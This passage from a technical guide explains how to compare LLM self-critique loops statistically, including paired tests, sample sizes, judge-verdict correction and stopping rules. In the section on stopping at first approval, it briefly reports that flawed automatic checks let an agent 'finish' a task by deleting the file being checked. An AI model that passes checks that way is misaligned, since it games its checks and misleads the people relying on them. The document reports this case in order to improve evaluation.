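The same formula, run backwards, gives the number of tasks a comparison needs. The developer chooses the smallest gap worth detecting and the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of paired tasks is

n = 7.85 × (q − gap²) / gap²

where q is the share of tasks that exactly one configuration gets right. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², and the 0.84 comes from the choice of 80% power.

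The strict and lenient critics in the earlier example differed by 4.4 points. If one task in ten comes out differently, detecting that gap takes about 400 paired tasks. With separate tasks for each configuration, it takes about 1,900 per configuration. The paired design needs 800 runs of a loop in total, compared with 3,800. Other cases are:

| Share of tasks decided differently | 2-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap |
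|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 860 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 1,740 | 620 |
| 30% | 5,900 | 2,600 | 930 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. With 200 tasks and a 10% share, a developer can reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more, and should know this before spending anything on comparing two similar prompts.

A pilot on the development tasks gives an estimate of q. Without a pilot, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single score. At 65% accuracy, this implies that about 23% of tasks come out differently and that the 4.4-point gap would need over 900 tasks. This estimate is probably pessimistic for two loops with the same generator, but it is safe for planning. Miller calculates that a 3-point gap needs 969 questions in one example, and suggests that new benchmarks should have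 at least 1,000.

Online calculators can mislead here, because most assume unpaired samples. Kotawala shows that a tempting shortcut, multiplying a calculator's output by one minus the correlation, gives only about half the tasks required with several popular tools. In one case it gave 515 instead of 1,028. The same paper compares paired and unpaired sample sizes on 40 real pairs of results and finds that the unpaired formula asks for a median of 2.15 times as many questions. (It attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

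The developer should also fix the number of tasks in advance. Adding tasks until the interval excludes zero makes it more likely that a difference due to chance will look real. Some methods allow continuous checking, but Kotawala found that on MMLU-Pro they needed about twice as many questions to detect the same gap.

### Small test sets

All the formulas so far except Wilson's and the exact test rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. With few tasks, the approximation can be poor. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the theorem for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated 80,000 test results, each on 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with known true accuracies, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

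With 100 questions, simple 95% intervals for one model contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap also fell short, even though it doesn't assume a bell curve. For a single score, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both performed well. In paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods came close to their stated confidence in small samples. Ordinary and clustered standard errors both failed on small sets of grouped questions.

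A small example shows why the bootstrap doesn't help. Suppose that on 20 tasks B alone is right on 4 and A alone on none. The formula gives B a 20-point lead with an interval from 2.5 to 37.5, and the bootstrap gives an interval from 5 to 40. Both intervals exclude zero, but the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125, because four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The bootstrap only redraws tasks from the test set, and A alone is right on none of them, so no redrawn set can favour A.

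The number of tasks that come out differently is therefore critical, and it can be small even in a large test set. If a lenient critic approves nearly every first draft, two versions of a loop may differ on only 4 of 400 tasks, and the comparison has the same problem as the one with 20 tasks. The exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 unless at least six tasks come out differently, and with exactly six, all must differ in the same direction.

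Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals as the general solution. For one configuration with S right answers out of N, the interval comes from the Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. For 20 out of 20, it starts at 84%, as Wilson's does. Their paired method models the correlation between the two sets of results, and they provide code. A simpler version, adapted from their recipe for the F1 score, adds one to each of the four cells in the paired table, draws several thousand sets of four proportions from the Dirichlet distribution with those parameters, and computes B's lead in each set. In the 20-task example, B is ahead with probability 97%, and the 95% interval for its lead just includes zero. In the 400-task example, the probability is 99.8%.

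The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian methods because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution those methods assume, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as the bell-curve method's, especially in small samples, so the case against using the simple interval in small tests still holds.

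The Wilson interval is a good default for one configuration at any sample size. For a paired difference, the formula or the bootstrap is adequate when the two configurations get different results on at least 25 or so tasks. With fewer such tasks, the developer should report the exact McNemar p-value and a Bayesian interval, and preferably collect more tasks.

### Overlapping intervals

Two configurations can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Many charts show a separate interval for each configuration, and readers tend to take overlap to mean there is no real difference. In the worked example, A's interval of 55.6% to 65.2% overlaps B's interval of 60.2% to 69.5%, but the paired test gives a p-value of 0.006. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), the intervals for Gemini and Grok overlapped, but Gemini was right on 17 of the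 23 patients on whom only one model was right, which gives a p-value of 0.035.

Overlap between intervals is a poor guide to whether two configurations differ, even for unpaired results. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so requiring a gap between them is much stricter than the usual 5% threshold. Developers often plot bars of one standard error instead, which are too lenient. When two of these just touch, the p-value is about 0.16, so results with a visible gap between their bars may still miss the 5% threshold. The chart needs to label which kind of bar it shows, and the best way to show a comparison is to plot the difference with its own interval.

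### Several configurations at once

Five configurations form ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, m. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and can detect more real differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

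Suppose a developer compares three new configurations with the current one and gets p-values of 0.006, 0.03 and 0.04. Each would be significant at the 0.05 level if tested alone. With the correction, the first passes because it is below 0.05/3, or 0.017. The second fails because it is above 0.05/2, or 0.025, and so the third fails as well. The confidence interval for the successful configuration should also be wider, extending 2.39 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. For a 4.5-point lead with the same standard error as before, it would run from 0.8 to 8.2 points.

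Correcting for multiple comparisons often changes the conclusions from real results. Holm's method raised the p-value for the comparison between Gemini and Grok from 0.035 to 0.104. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. Comparing more pairs also requires a larger test set. According to Kotawala, testing 40 pairs with the Bonferroni correction takes 2.11 times as many tasks per pair as testing one.

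The number of comparisons to correct for includes those the developer looked at and dropped. Patodiya chose the best of 24 model files after seeing the results, and therefore corrected for all 276 possible pairs. Naming one main comparison in the written plan and labeling the rest exploratory is more efficient. None of these corrections removes the inflation in the winner's own score. Removing it requires scoring the winner on new tasks.

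### Showing that a cheaper loop is good enough

Sometimes the developer hopes to find no difference, for example when a smaller critic or a lower round limit would save money. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the two loops perform equally well, because a small test gives a p-value above 0.05 for almost any two loops.

A non-inferiority test checks whether a cheaper loop is accurate enough to replace a more expensive one. The developer first sets a margin, the largest loss of accuracy that the savings would justify. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) says that the margin should come from knowledge of the application, so that smaller differences don't matter in practice. The developer then computes a confidence interval for the cheaper loop's accuracy minus the more expensive loop's accuracy. The cheaper loop passes if the lower end of this interval is above the negative of the margin.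 By convention, the test uses a 90% interval (1.645 standard errors on each side), since only the lower end matters.

Suppose that, out of 400 tasks, only the cheaper loop is correct on 18 and only the more expensive loop is correct on 22. The cheaper loop trails by 1 point, with a McNemar p-value of 0.64 and a 90% interval from −3.6 to 1.6. With a margin of 3 points, the cheaper loop does not pass because the interval extends below −3, even though the difference is far from significant. If the same proportions held on 1,000 tasks, the interval would run from −2.6 to 0.6, and the cheaper loop would pass.

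Suppose the two loops get different results on one task in ten and the margin is 3 points. If the loops are equally good, the cheaper one needs about 690 tasks for an 80% chance of passing. If it is actually 1 point worse, it needs about 1,550.

Patodiya ran such a comparison between two versions of a coding model on 542 tasks. The smaller model solved 48 tasks that the larger one missed, and the larger one solved 45 that the smaller one missed. The 90% interval for the smaller model's lead ran from −2.4 to 3.5 points, with the lower end inside the 3-point margin, and the larger model used about twice as much energy per solved task. The comparison is weaker because Patodiya set the margin after seeing the data, as the paper acknowledges. A 2-point margin would have reversed the verdict, so the margin belongs in the plan written before the test.

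### A specimen report

A reader needs enough detail to check the interval and to see what kind of tasks it applies to. Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of groups, the paired difference with its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the two sets of scores. The four-cell counts are even better for right-or-wrong scores, because a reader can calculate all the rest from them, apart from any correction for groups. A self-critique loop also needs its cost and its approval rates in the report, with the approval rates clearly separate from the result. For the worked example, with an invented cost and invented approval rates, the report could read:

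Configurations A (current critic prompt) and B (stricter critic prompt) each ran once on the same 400 held-out tasks, no two from the same source document. Both used the same models, three-verdict limit and stopping rule. Every final output, including those the critic never approved, was scored against an answer key that neither loop could read. B was right on 260 tasks (65.0%, 95% Wilson interval 60.2% to 69.5%) and A on 242 (60.5%, 55.6% to 65.2%). Both were right on 231, only B on 29, only A on 11, and neither on 129. B's accuracy was 4.5 points higher (paired 95% interval 1.4 to 7.6; exact McNemar p = 0.006). The team chose this comparison, the number of tasks and the analysis before opening the test set, and made no other comparison on it. B used 1.3 times as many tokens per task. The critic approved 99.8% of A's outputs and 96.0% of B's.

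## Can a few reference labels correct the critic's verdicts?

The comparison in the last section required a reference score for every output. If an expert has to produce each score, a developer may be able to afford 200 but not 2,000, while the critic can judge all 2,000 cheaply. One compromise is to have the expert label a random sample, use these calibration labels to estimate how often the critic errs, and correct its verdicts on the rest.

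### Working backwards from the approval rate

The approval formula, A = f + (t − f)C, gives the approval rate for any level of correctness. Subtracting f and dividing by t − f gives the level of correctness behind an approval rate:

C = (A − f) / (t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here, the developer measures A on many outputs and estimates t and f from the labelled ones. The denominator of the estimate is the critic's discrimination, J.

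The strict critic from the earlier example, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.5, approved 74% of the first drafts. The formula gives (0.74 − 0.5)/0.4, or 60% correct, which is right. After three rounds the loop had approved 96.4% of the outputs, and the same calculation gives an impossible 116%, while the true figure was 65%.

The formula fails here because t and f describe a single fresh verdict, while the final approval rate counts every output that passed any of up to three verdicts. The developer could instead use t and f for the whole loop, but these are almost 1.00 and 0.90, so close that a small error in either would make the estimate very inaccurate. It works better to apply the formula to one fresh verdict on each final output. If 76% of those verdicts are approvals, as calculated earlier for independent verdicts, the formula gives (0.76 − 0.5)/0.4, or 65%.

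Either way, the labels must come from the loop's final outputs, including those the critic never approved. The loop tends to remove the mistakes that the critic catches, so f is probably higher for final outputs than for first drafts. If f has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 and the critic approves 83% of the final outputs, a developer who still uses the old f will estimate that 82.5% of them are correct, when the true figure is 65%.

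### Starting from the labelled average

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses the labels only to learn the critic's error rates. It ignores the most direct evidence they contain, which is the share of labelled outputs that are right. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, start from that share. Their method improves on prediction-powered inference, a technique for sciences in which measurements are scarce and a model's predictions are plentiful. For a reference score, the estimate is

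C = C_L + w(A_U − A_L)

where C_L is the share of labelled outputs that are right, A_L is the critic's approval rate on those same outputs, and A_U is its approval rate on the unlabelled ones. If the critic approves more of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average, and the formula raises the estimate.

The weight w controls how far to trust that signal. With w = 0, the estimate is the labelled average. With w = 1, it is the approval rate on the unlabelled outputs minus the approval gap in the labelled sample, which is the original form of prediction-powered inference. PPI++ chooses the weight that makes the estimate least variable. For right-or-wrong labels and yes-or-no verdicts, that weight is

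w = J × C(1 − C) / (A(1 − A)(1 + m/N))

with m labelled and N unlabelled outputs. A critic with no discrimination gets a weight of zero.

Suppose a loop has produced 2,200 final outputs, and the critic gives a fresh verdict on each. An expert labels a random 200 of them and finds 130 right and 70 wrong. The critic approved 117 of the right ones and 35 of the wrong ones, so t is 0.9, f is 0.5 and A_L is 76%. The critic approved 78% of the other 2,000. The weight is 0.48.

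| Method | Estimated share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, uncorrected | 78% | 76% to 80% |
| The 200 labels alone | 65% | 58% to 72% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70% | 57% to 83% |
| PPI++ | 66% | 60% to 72% |

The uncorrected approval rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval is for how often the critic approves, not for the average reference label. The 2-point difference in approval between the labelled and unlabelled outputs moves the Rogan–Gladen estimate 5 points away from the labelled average, but moves the PPI++ estimate only 1 point. The Rogan–Gladen interval is also twice as wide as the one from the labels alone, so in this case the developer would have done better to ignore the critic than to correct it this way.

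### Where the width of the interval comes from

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen estimate to language-model judges. The variance has three parts, all divided by J²:

[A(1 − A)/N + (1 − C)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + C² t(1 − t)/m₁] / J²

The first part comes from measuring approval on N outputs, the next from estimating f on the m₀ labelled outputs that are wrong, and the last from estimating t on the m₁ that are right. In the example, the approval rate contributes only 11% of the variance, so collecting more verdicts would hardly narrow the interval. (For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary observations to each rate, which makes the interval more reliable.)

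Dividing by J makes the estimate unstable when the critic discriminates poorly. A one-point error in the approval rate moves the estimate by 2.5 points when J = 0.4, but by 20 points for the lenient critic, whose J is 0.05. Its estimated J could easily be zero or negative, which would make the formula unusable.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of models that recommend products and films, had a similar problem. Its film data included only three labelled examples of recommendations missing from the catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

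PPI++ never divides by J. Its variance is

C(1 − C)/m × (1 − ρ²N/(N + m))

where ρ is the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the reference labels. The first factor is the variance from the labels alone, and the critic can only reduce it. When there are many more unlabelled outputs than labelled ones, ρ² is roughly the share of labels that the critic saves. The next table assumes that 65% of outputs are right and that verdicts are unlimited.

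| Verdicts | t | f | Labels saved by PPI++ | Width of Rogan–Gladen interval, relative to labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient critic, fresh verdict | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1% | 10.5 times |
| Strict loop's own final approval | 1.00 | 0.90 | 6% | 4.1 times |
| Strict critic, fresh verdict | 0.90 | 0.50 | 20% | 2.0 times |
| A better critic | 0.90 | 0.20 | 49% | 1.0 times |
| An excellent critic | 0.95 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.5 times |

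Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with many labels and yes-or-no verdicts, no standard method has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best weight, and that the Rogan–Gladen estimate always has a larger one unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, 10% of which were available to the methods. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen, which at the upper end is wide enough to rule out almost nothing.

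Even with PPI++, the judges probably saved no labels. By the ordinary formula, the 41 to 49 visible votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges' estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46.

That fits the analysis in *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Angelopoulos and colleagues describe PPI++ as always improving on the labels alone, but the guarantee holds only as the number of labels becomes large. With few labels, PPI++ must estimate its weight from the same small sample, and errors in the weight can add more error to the final estimate than the critic's verdicts remove. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between verdicts and labels exceeds 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.14 for 50 labels and 0.24 for 20. The exact threshold is different for right-or-wrong data, but the principle is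 the same.

Mani and colleagues also found that the usual PPI++ interval tends to be too narrow, because it uses the same labels to choose the weight and to estimate the remaining uncertainty. A remedy is to split the labels in half, estimate the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. This loses some precision, and for normally distributed data with 50 labels, it raises the required correlation to 0.21.

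### A test against human votes

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They wanted to estimate each model's win rate, so an output counted as "right" if people preferred it to its rival. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs for six older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. In each of 100 random splits, the researchers used human votes on 10% of the pairs for calibration and applied the correction to estimate the win rate on the other 90%.

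The raw verdicts were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. They were 18 to 27 points wide, which is narrow enough to separate GPT-4 from LLaMA-13B but too wide to separate two versions of a self-critique loop.

Removing the bias did not always produce a better ranking. With three other judges, Lee and colleagues counted how often the estimates put all six models in the same order as the human votes:

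| Judge | Share of pairs labelled | Correct order from raw verdicts | Correct order after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models well, and a correction based on few labels mostly added noise. The correction didn't help until 40% of the pairs had labels.

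Lee and colleagues also asked whether a developer should skip the judge and average the human labels. If a critic is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, and verdicts are unlimited, the Rogan–Gladen estimate beats the labels alone only when that accuracy is above 85%, assuming half the outputs are right. The threshold rises to 89% when 80% of outputs are right and to 93% when 90% are. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences.

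One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction over PPI++ is that the labelled sample can have a different share of right outputs from the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues simulated this by holding the true accuracy at 50% and varying the accuracy of the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same advantage over its own method, which learns how a judge's numeric score relates to correctness. That method was off by 14 points when the share of right outputs in the calibration set was 30% or 70%, while the average Rogan–Gladen error stayed below 1 point. Without such a shift, however, the paper's method gave intervals nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's.

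A developer might therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen when the only labels are old ones from a harder or easier set of tasks. The method still assumes that t and f are the same in both sets.

### A correction that made the wrong answer more confident

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the benchmark's answer key. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

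Fiedler tried two ways to obtain labels. With shared calibration, the developer labels only Qwen's answers and uses the resulting t and f for both models, as someone might after replacing an existing model with a new one. With separate calibration, the developer labels answers from both. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, estimated from Mistral Large's verdicts, with 95% intervals.

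| Method | Labels | Maths (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | None | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen | Qwen's answers only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen | Both models, twice as many labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | Both models, same total as shared | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
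| PPI++ | Both models, twice as many labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large approved 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The other judge was almost as lopsided against Gemma, even though it belongs to the same model family as Gemma.

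Correcting with shared labels turned a deficit of 12.7 points into one of 33. When both models use the same t and f, the f terms cancel, and the corrected difference is the raw difference in approval divided by J. Qwen's J was 0.38, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. As long as the shared J is positive, the correction enlarges the gap but can't change which model is ahead, even if the wrong one is.

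Separate labels corrected the direction only when used with PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen estimate with separate labels had an interval more than 100 points wide because the judge's J on Gemma's answers was just 0.09. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points, roughly three times the true lead, and its intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler used a single random split, and with a judge this weak PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, so the overestimate may well come from calibration questions that happened to suit Gemma. The second judge's results are not independent confirmation because they depend on the same split.

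Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference between the two values with its confidence interval, before trusting a correction. In biology, both were clear warnings. In maths, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to show that sharing labels is safe.

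Raw verdicts can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts put Gemma ahead of Qwen by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. But they also put Gemma's accuracy at 72% when it was 33%, and Qwen's at 70% when it was 31%, so the gap was accurate only because the two errors were nearly equal.

### Separate labels for each loop

Changing a loop's generator, critic or round limit can change t and f, as explained earlier, so each configuration needs its own labels.

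If the developer labels only the first configuration's outputs, the correction divides the extra approval caused by any change in t or f by J₁, the critic's discrimination on those outputs. Suppose the second configuration is 65% correct, J₁ is 0.4, and f rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while t stays the same. The raw approval rate rises by 3.5 points and the corrected score by nearly 9, with no improvement in the outputs. Fiedler's simulations show the same amplification. With a judge whose J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, shared Rogan–Gladen calibration was more biased than the raw verdicts.

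A developer comparing two critics has to choose which one gives the fresh verdicts. Suppose critic X runs inside one loop, critic Y runs inside the other, and X judges both sets of final outputs. The first loop has already filtered its outputs through X, so X will probably have a higher f on them than on the other loop's. Using a judge that took part in neither loop reduces the first loop's advantage, but the developer needs separate labels to check whether any remains.

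The expert should label both configurations' outputs on the same tasks, to preserve the pairing from the last section, without seeing the critic's verdicts. The audit of recommenders acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which could have biased the human labels towards it. The paired bootstrap now needs to resample the labelled and unlabelled tasks separately.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, extend PPI++ to paired comparisons and test it on six machine translation datasets. The method replaces each output's label and verdict with the difference between the two systems' labels on a task and the difference between their verdicts. The share of labels it saves is roughly the squared correlation between these two differences when unlabelled tasks far outnumber labelled ones. Squaring removes the sign, so even a judge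 that tends to prefer the worse system saves labels.

For two similar loops, this correlation is likely to be low. In the last section's example, the two configurations got different results on only 10% of the tasks. Suppose the strict critic judges each output separately. If its errors on the two outputs for a task are independent, most of the differences between its verdicts are noise, and using them reduces the number of labels needed by only about 5%. If it always gives both outputs the same verdict when both are right or both are wrong, the reduction is about 32%. The true figure is probably between these, and closer to 32% when the two loops often return the same answer.

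### When to score everything instead

If an answer key or test suite already exists, scoring every output takes little effort, so there is no need to correct the critic's verdicts. The method is worth considering when each label takes an expert's time and many outputs already exist, for example in the logs of a deployed system.

Whether the verdicts are worth using depends on how much a label costs relative to a verdict. In the worked example, 200 labels and 2,200 verdicts gave PPI++ about the same precision as 247 labels alone. The verdicts replaced 47 labels, so they save money only if a label costs more than about 46 verdicts. A smaller unlabelled set lowers that threshold, but not below about 17. *Causal Judge Evaluation* puts the cost of a reference label at about 16 times that of a judge's score, and at that ratio the developer should just buy more labels. An hour of a specialist's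 time may cost thousands of times as much as a verdict, and then even a 20% saving is worthwhile.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of producing the outputs. Each additional unlabelled output requires a full run of the loop, with several calls to the generator and the critic. If the outputs don't exist yet, these runs may cost far more than the verdicts.

A pilot of about 50 labels on the development tasks gives an estimate of the critic's J with a wide interval. If J looks lower than about 0.4, the critic will probably save less than a fifth of the labels for a single configuration, and an even smaller share for a comparison. In that case it is simpler to label as many outputs as the budget allows and report the labelled average, or the paired difference, with the ordinary interval.

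## When should a loop with an unreliable critic stop?

Reference labels from earlier runs can help a developer decide when a loop should stop, because they show how often a revision fixes a bad draft and how often it spoils a good one. Most loops don't use such labels and stop at the critic's first approval or after a fixed number of rounds.

### Stopping at the first approval

This rule works when the critic is almost always right. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) had small language models write Python programs and revise them after seeing the error messages from executed tests. Llama 3.2 3B solved 46.7% of the HumanEval problems in one attempt and 57.3% with a loop that stopped as soon as a program passed. Without that rule, every extra round lowered the score because the model often broke programs that already worked. However, the gain is inflated because the benchmark's own tests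 were used both to stop the loop and to score the programs.

Each new round gives a less reliable critic another chance to approve faulty work. Hand-written checks have this problem too. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) audited the automatic checks in its own catalogue of agent loops and found 47 that passed when the thing they were checking was missing, so an agent could finish on its first attempt by deleting the file. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but they accepted 23.3% of work damaged in new ways. At that rate, the earlier formula for independent verdicts gives a 73% chance that at least one of five faulty drafts would pass.

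Retrying does not by itself make approvals less trustworthy. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that if every attempt is an independent draft and the check stays the same, the share of wrong outputs among the accepted ones doesn't depend on the retry limit. But in the earlier example with the strict critic, where the generator revised rejected drafts instead of starting over, that share rose from 27% to 33% over three rounds.

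### Running a fixed number of rounds

A fixed schedule ignores the critic's verdict, so it also revises drafts that are already right. The resulting harm varies widely. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), the first correction produced most of the improvement on six benchmarks. Qwen3-4B kept improving through three forced rounds, while Qwen3-8B peaked at the second and declined slightly at the third. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) likewise found that further rounds kept fixing wrong answers and made few correct ones wrong. By contrast, five forced revisions in an experiment by Wu and colleagues reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%.

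Extra rounds may be wasted even when they do no harm. Shrivastava replayed several stopping rules over the same saved drafts for 60 HotpotQA questions. Stopping after one round used 86% fewer tokens than running all six and scored 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could be chance. Stopping when successive drafts hardly differed in meaning used 38% fewer tokens, with no detectable loss of quality. Asking a model to score every draft before deciding used 129% more tokens than the six-round loop and didn't improve the answers.

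Returning the best-scoring round for each question would have gained 0.115, but this rule requires knowing the correct answers, and part of the gain is due to luck.

### When another revision is worth it

Wu and colleagues derive a rule called VRR-Stop, for "verify-repair-repeat", from the repair and damage rates. Let b be the probability that the current draft is right, given all the verdicts so far. A revision can help only if the draft is wrong, which has probability 1 − b, and it then succeeds at the repair rate r. It can do harm only if the draft is right, and it then does so at the damage rate d. The expected change in the probability of a right answer is

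r(1 − b) − db

This is positive only when

b < r / (r + d)

Wu and colleagues write the repair rate as α and the damage rate as β, so their threshold is α/(α + β). This formula is the earlier break-even condition applied to one draft instead of a whole batch.

In the worked example with r = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the threshold is 67%. A draft that the strict critic approves in the first round has a 73% chance of being right, so the loop should stop. A draft it first approves in the second round has only a 50% chance, and another revision would raise that by about 5 points. A loop that stops at the first approval would accept both drafts.

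If a revision must raise the probability of a right answer by at least τ to be worth making, the threshold becomes (r − τ)/(r + d). With r = 0.423 and d = 0.020, which Wu and colleagues measured in their most favourable setting, the threshold is 95% at τ = 0 and 84% at τ = 0.05.

The critic's error rates do not affect the threshold, but the loop needs them to calculate b. The rule also looks only one revision ahead, so it doesn't account for benefits that arrive only after several revisions.

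### How verdicts change the belief

The loop starts by setting b to the share of first drafts that were right in earlier runs. The critic then judges the current draft eight times. Each approval multiplies the odds that the draft is right by t/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f).

In the stress test described below, 70% of first drafts were right, t was 0.823 and f was 0.364. An approval therefore multiplies the odds that a draft is right by 2.26, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.28. If the critic approves a first draft five times out of eight, the odds rise from 2.33 to 2.97, and b rises from 70% to 75%.

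The repair rate in that test was 0.320 and the damage rate was 0.786, which gives a threshold of 29%. The answer's 75% chance of being right is above that, so the loop should stop. Another revision would cut the chance to about 24%. With the favourable rates, it would raise the chance from 75% to about 84%.

With four approvals instead of five, b would be 27%, just below the stress test's threshold, and the loop would revise. The new draft would start with a probability of (1 − d)b + r(1 − b), or 29%, and the critic would then judge it eight times.

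One vote moved b by 48 points because the calculation treats the eight verdicts as independent. Verdicts from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the real evidence is weaker. The rule can also stop on a draft that is probably wrong. A second draft with five approvals would have a 34% chance of being right, but the rule would still stop because another revision would, on average, make it worse.

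### The stress test

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-3B as both generator and critic. They deliberately corrupted the copy of the problem that the generator saw when revising, in one case changing "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes". The critic still saw the original problem, and the answer key still matched it.

| Stopping rule | Right answers | Average revisions |
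|---|---|---|
| No revision | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when most of the eight verdicts approve | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least seven of the eight approve | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always revise once | 24.6% | 1 |
| Always revise five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| VRR-Stop with the true rates | 69.4% | 0.89 |

VRR-Stop beat no revision by 2.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 4.8), so the experiment doesn't show that the loop was worth running. It beat five forced revisions by 60.6 points, but that baseline is weak because revision was so destructive. Requiring more approvals made the results worse because it sent more correct drafts back for revision.

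The last row is also awkward for the method, because VRR-Stop did better than the same rule with the true rates even though its estimate of f was 0.19 too low. VRR-Stop needs labels only for r and d, which it estimates from at most 300 before-and-after pairs. It estimates t and f without labels, by fitting two groups of drafts to the counts of approvals. The low estimate of f probably helped by making the rule stop more often. With f that low, a split of four approvals and four rejections leaves b at about 71%, so the loop stops instead of revising.

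### Other settings, and a safer fallback

When calibration is unreliable, Wu and colleagues recommend a fallback called VRR-Guard, which keeps the earlier draft unless a new one gets at least five more approvals out of eight. The table gives the share of correct answers under each rule. "Mismatched" marks the settings with corrupted prompts, and BFCL is a benchmark of calls to software tools.

| Setting | No revision | Five revisions | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
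|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, normal prompts | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, mismatched | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K, mismatched | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, mismatched | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
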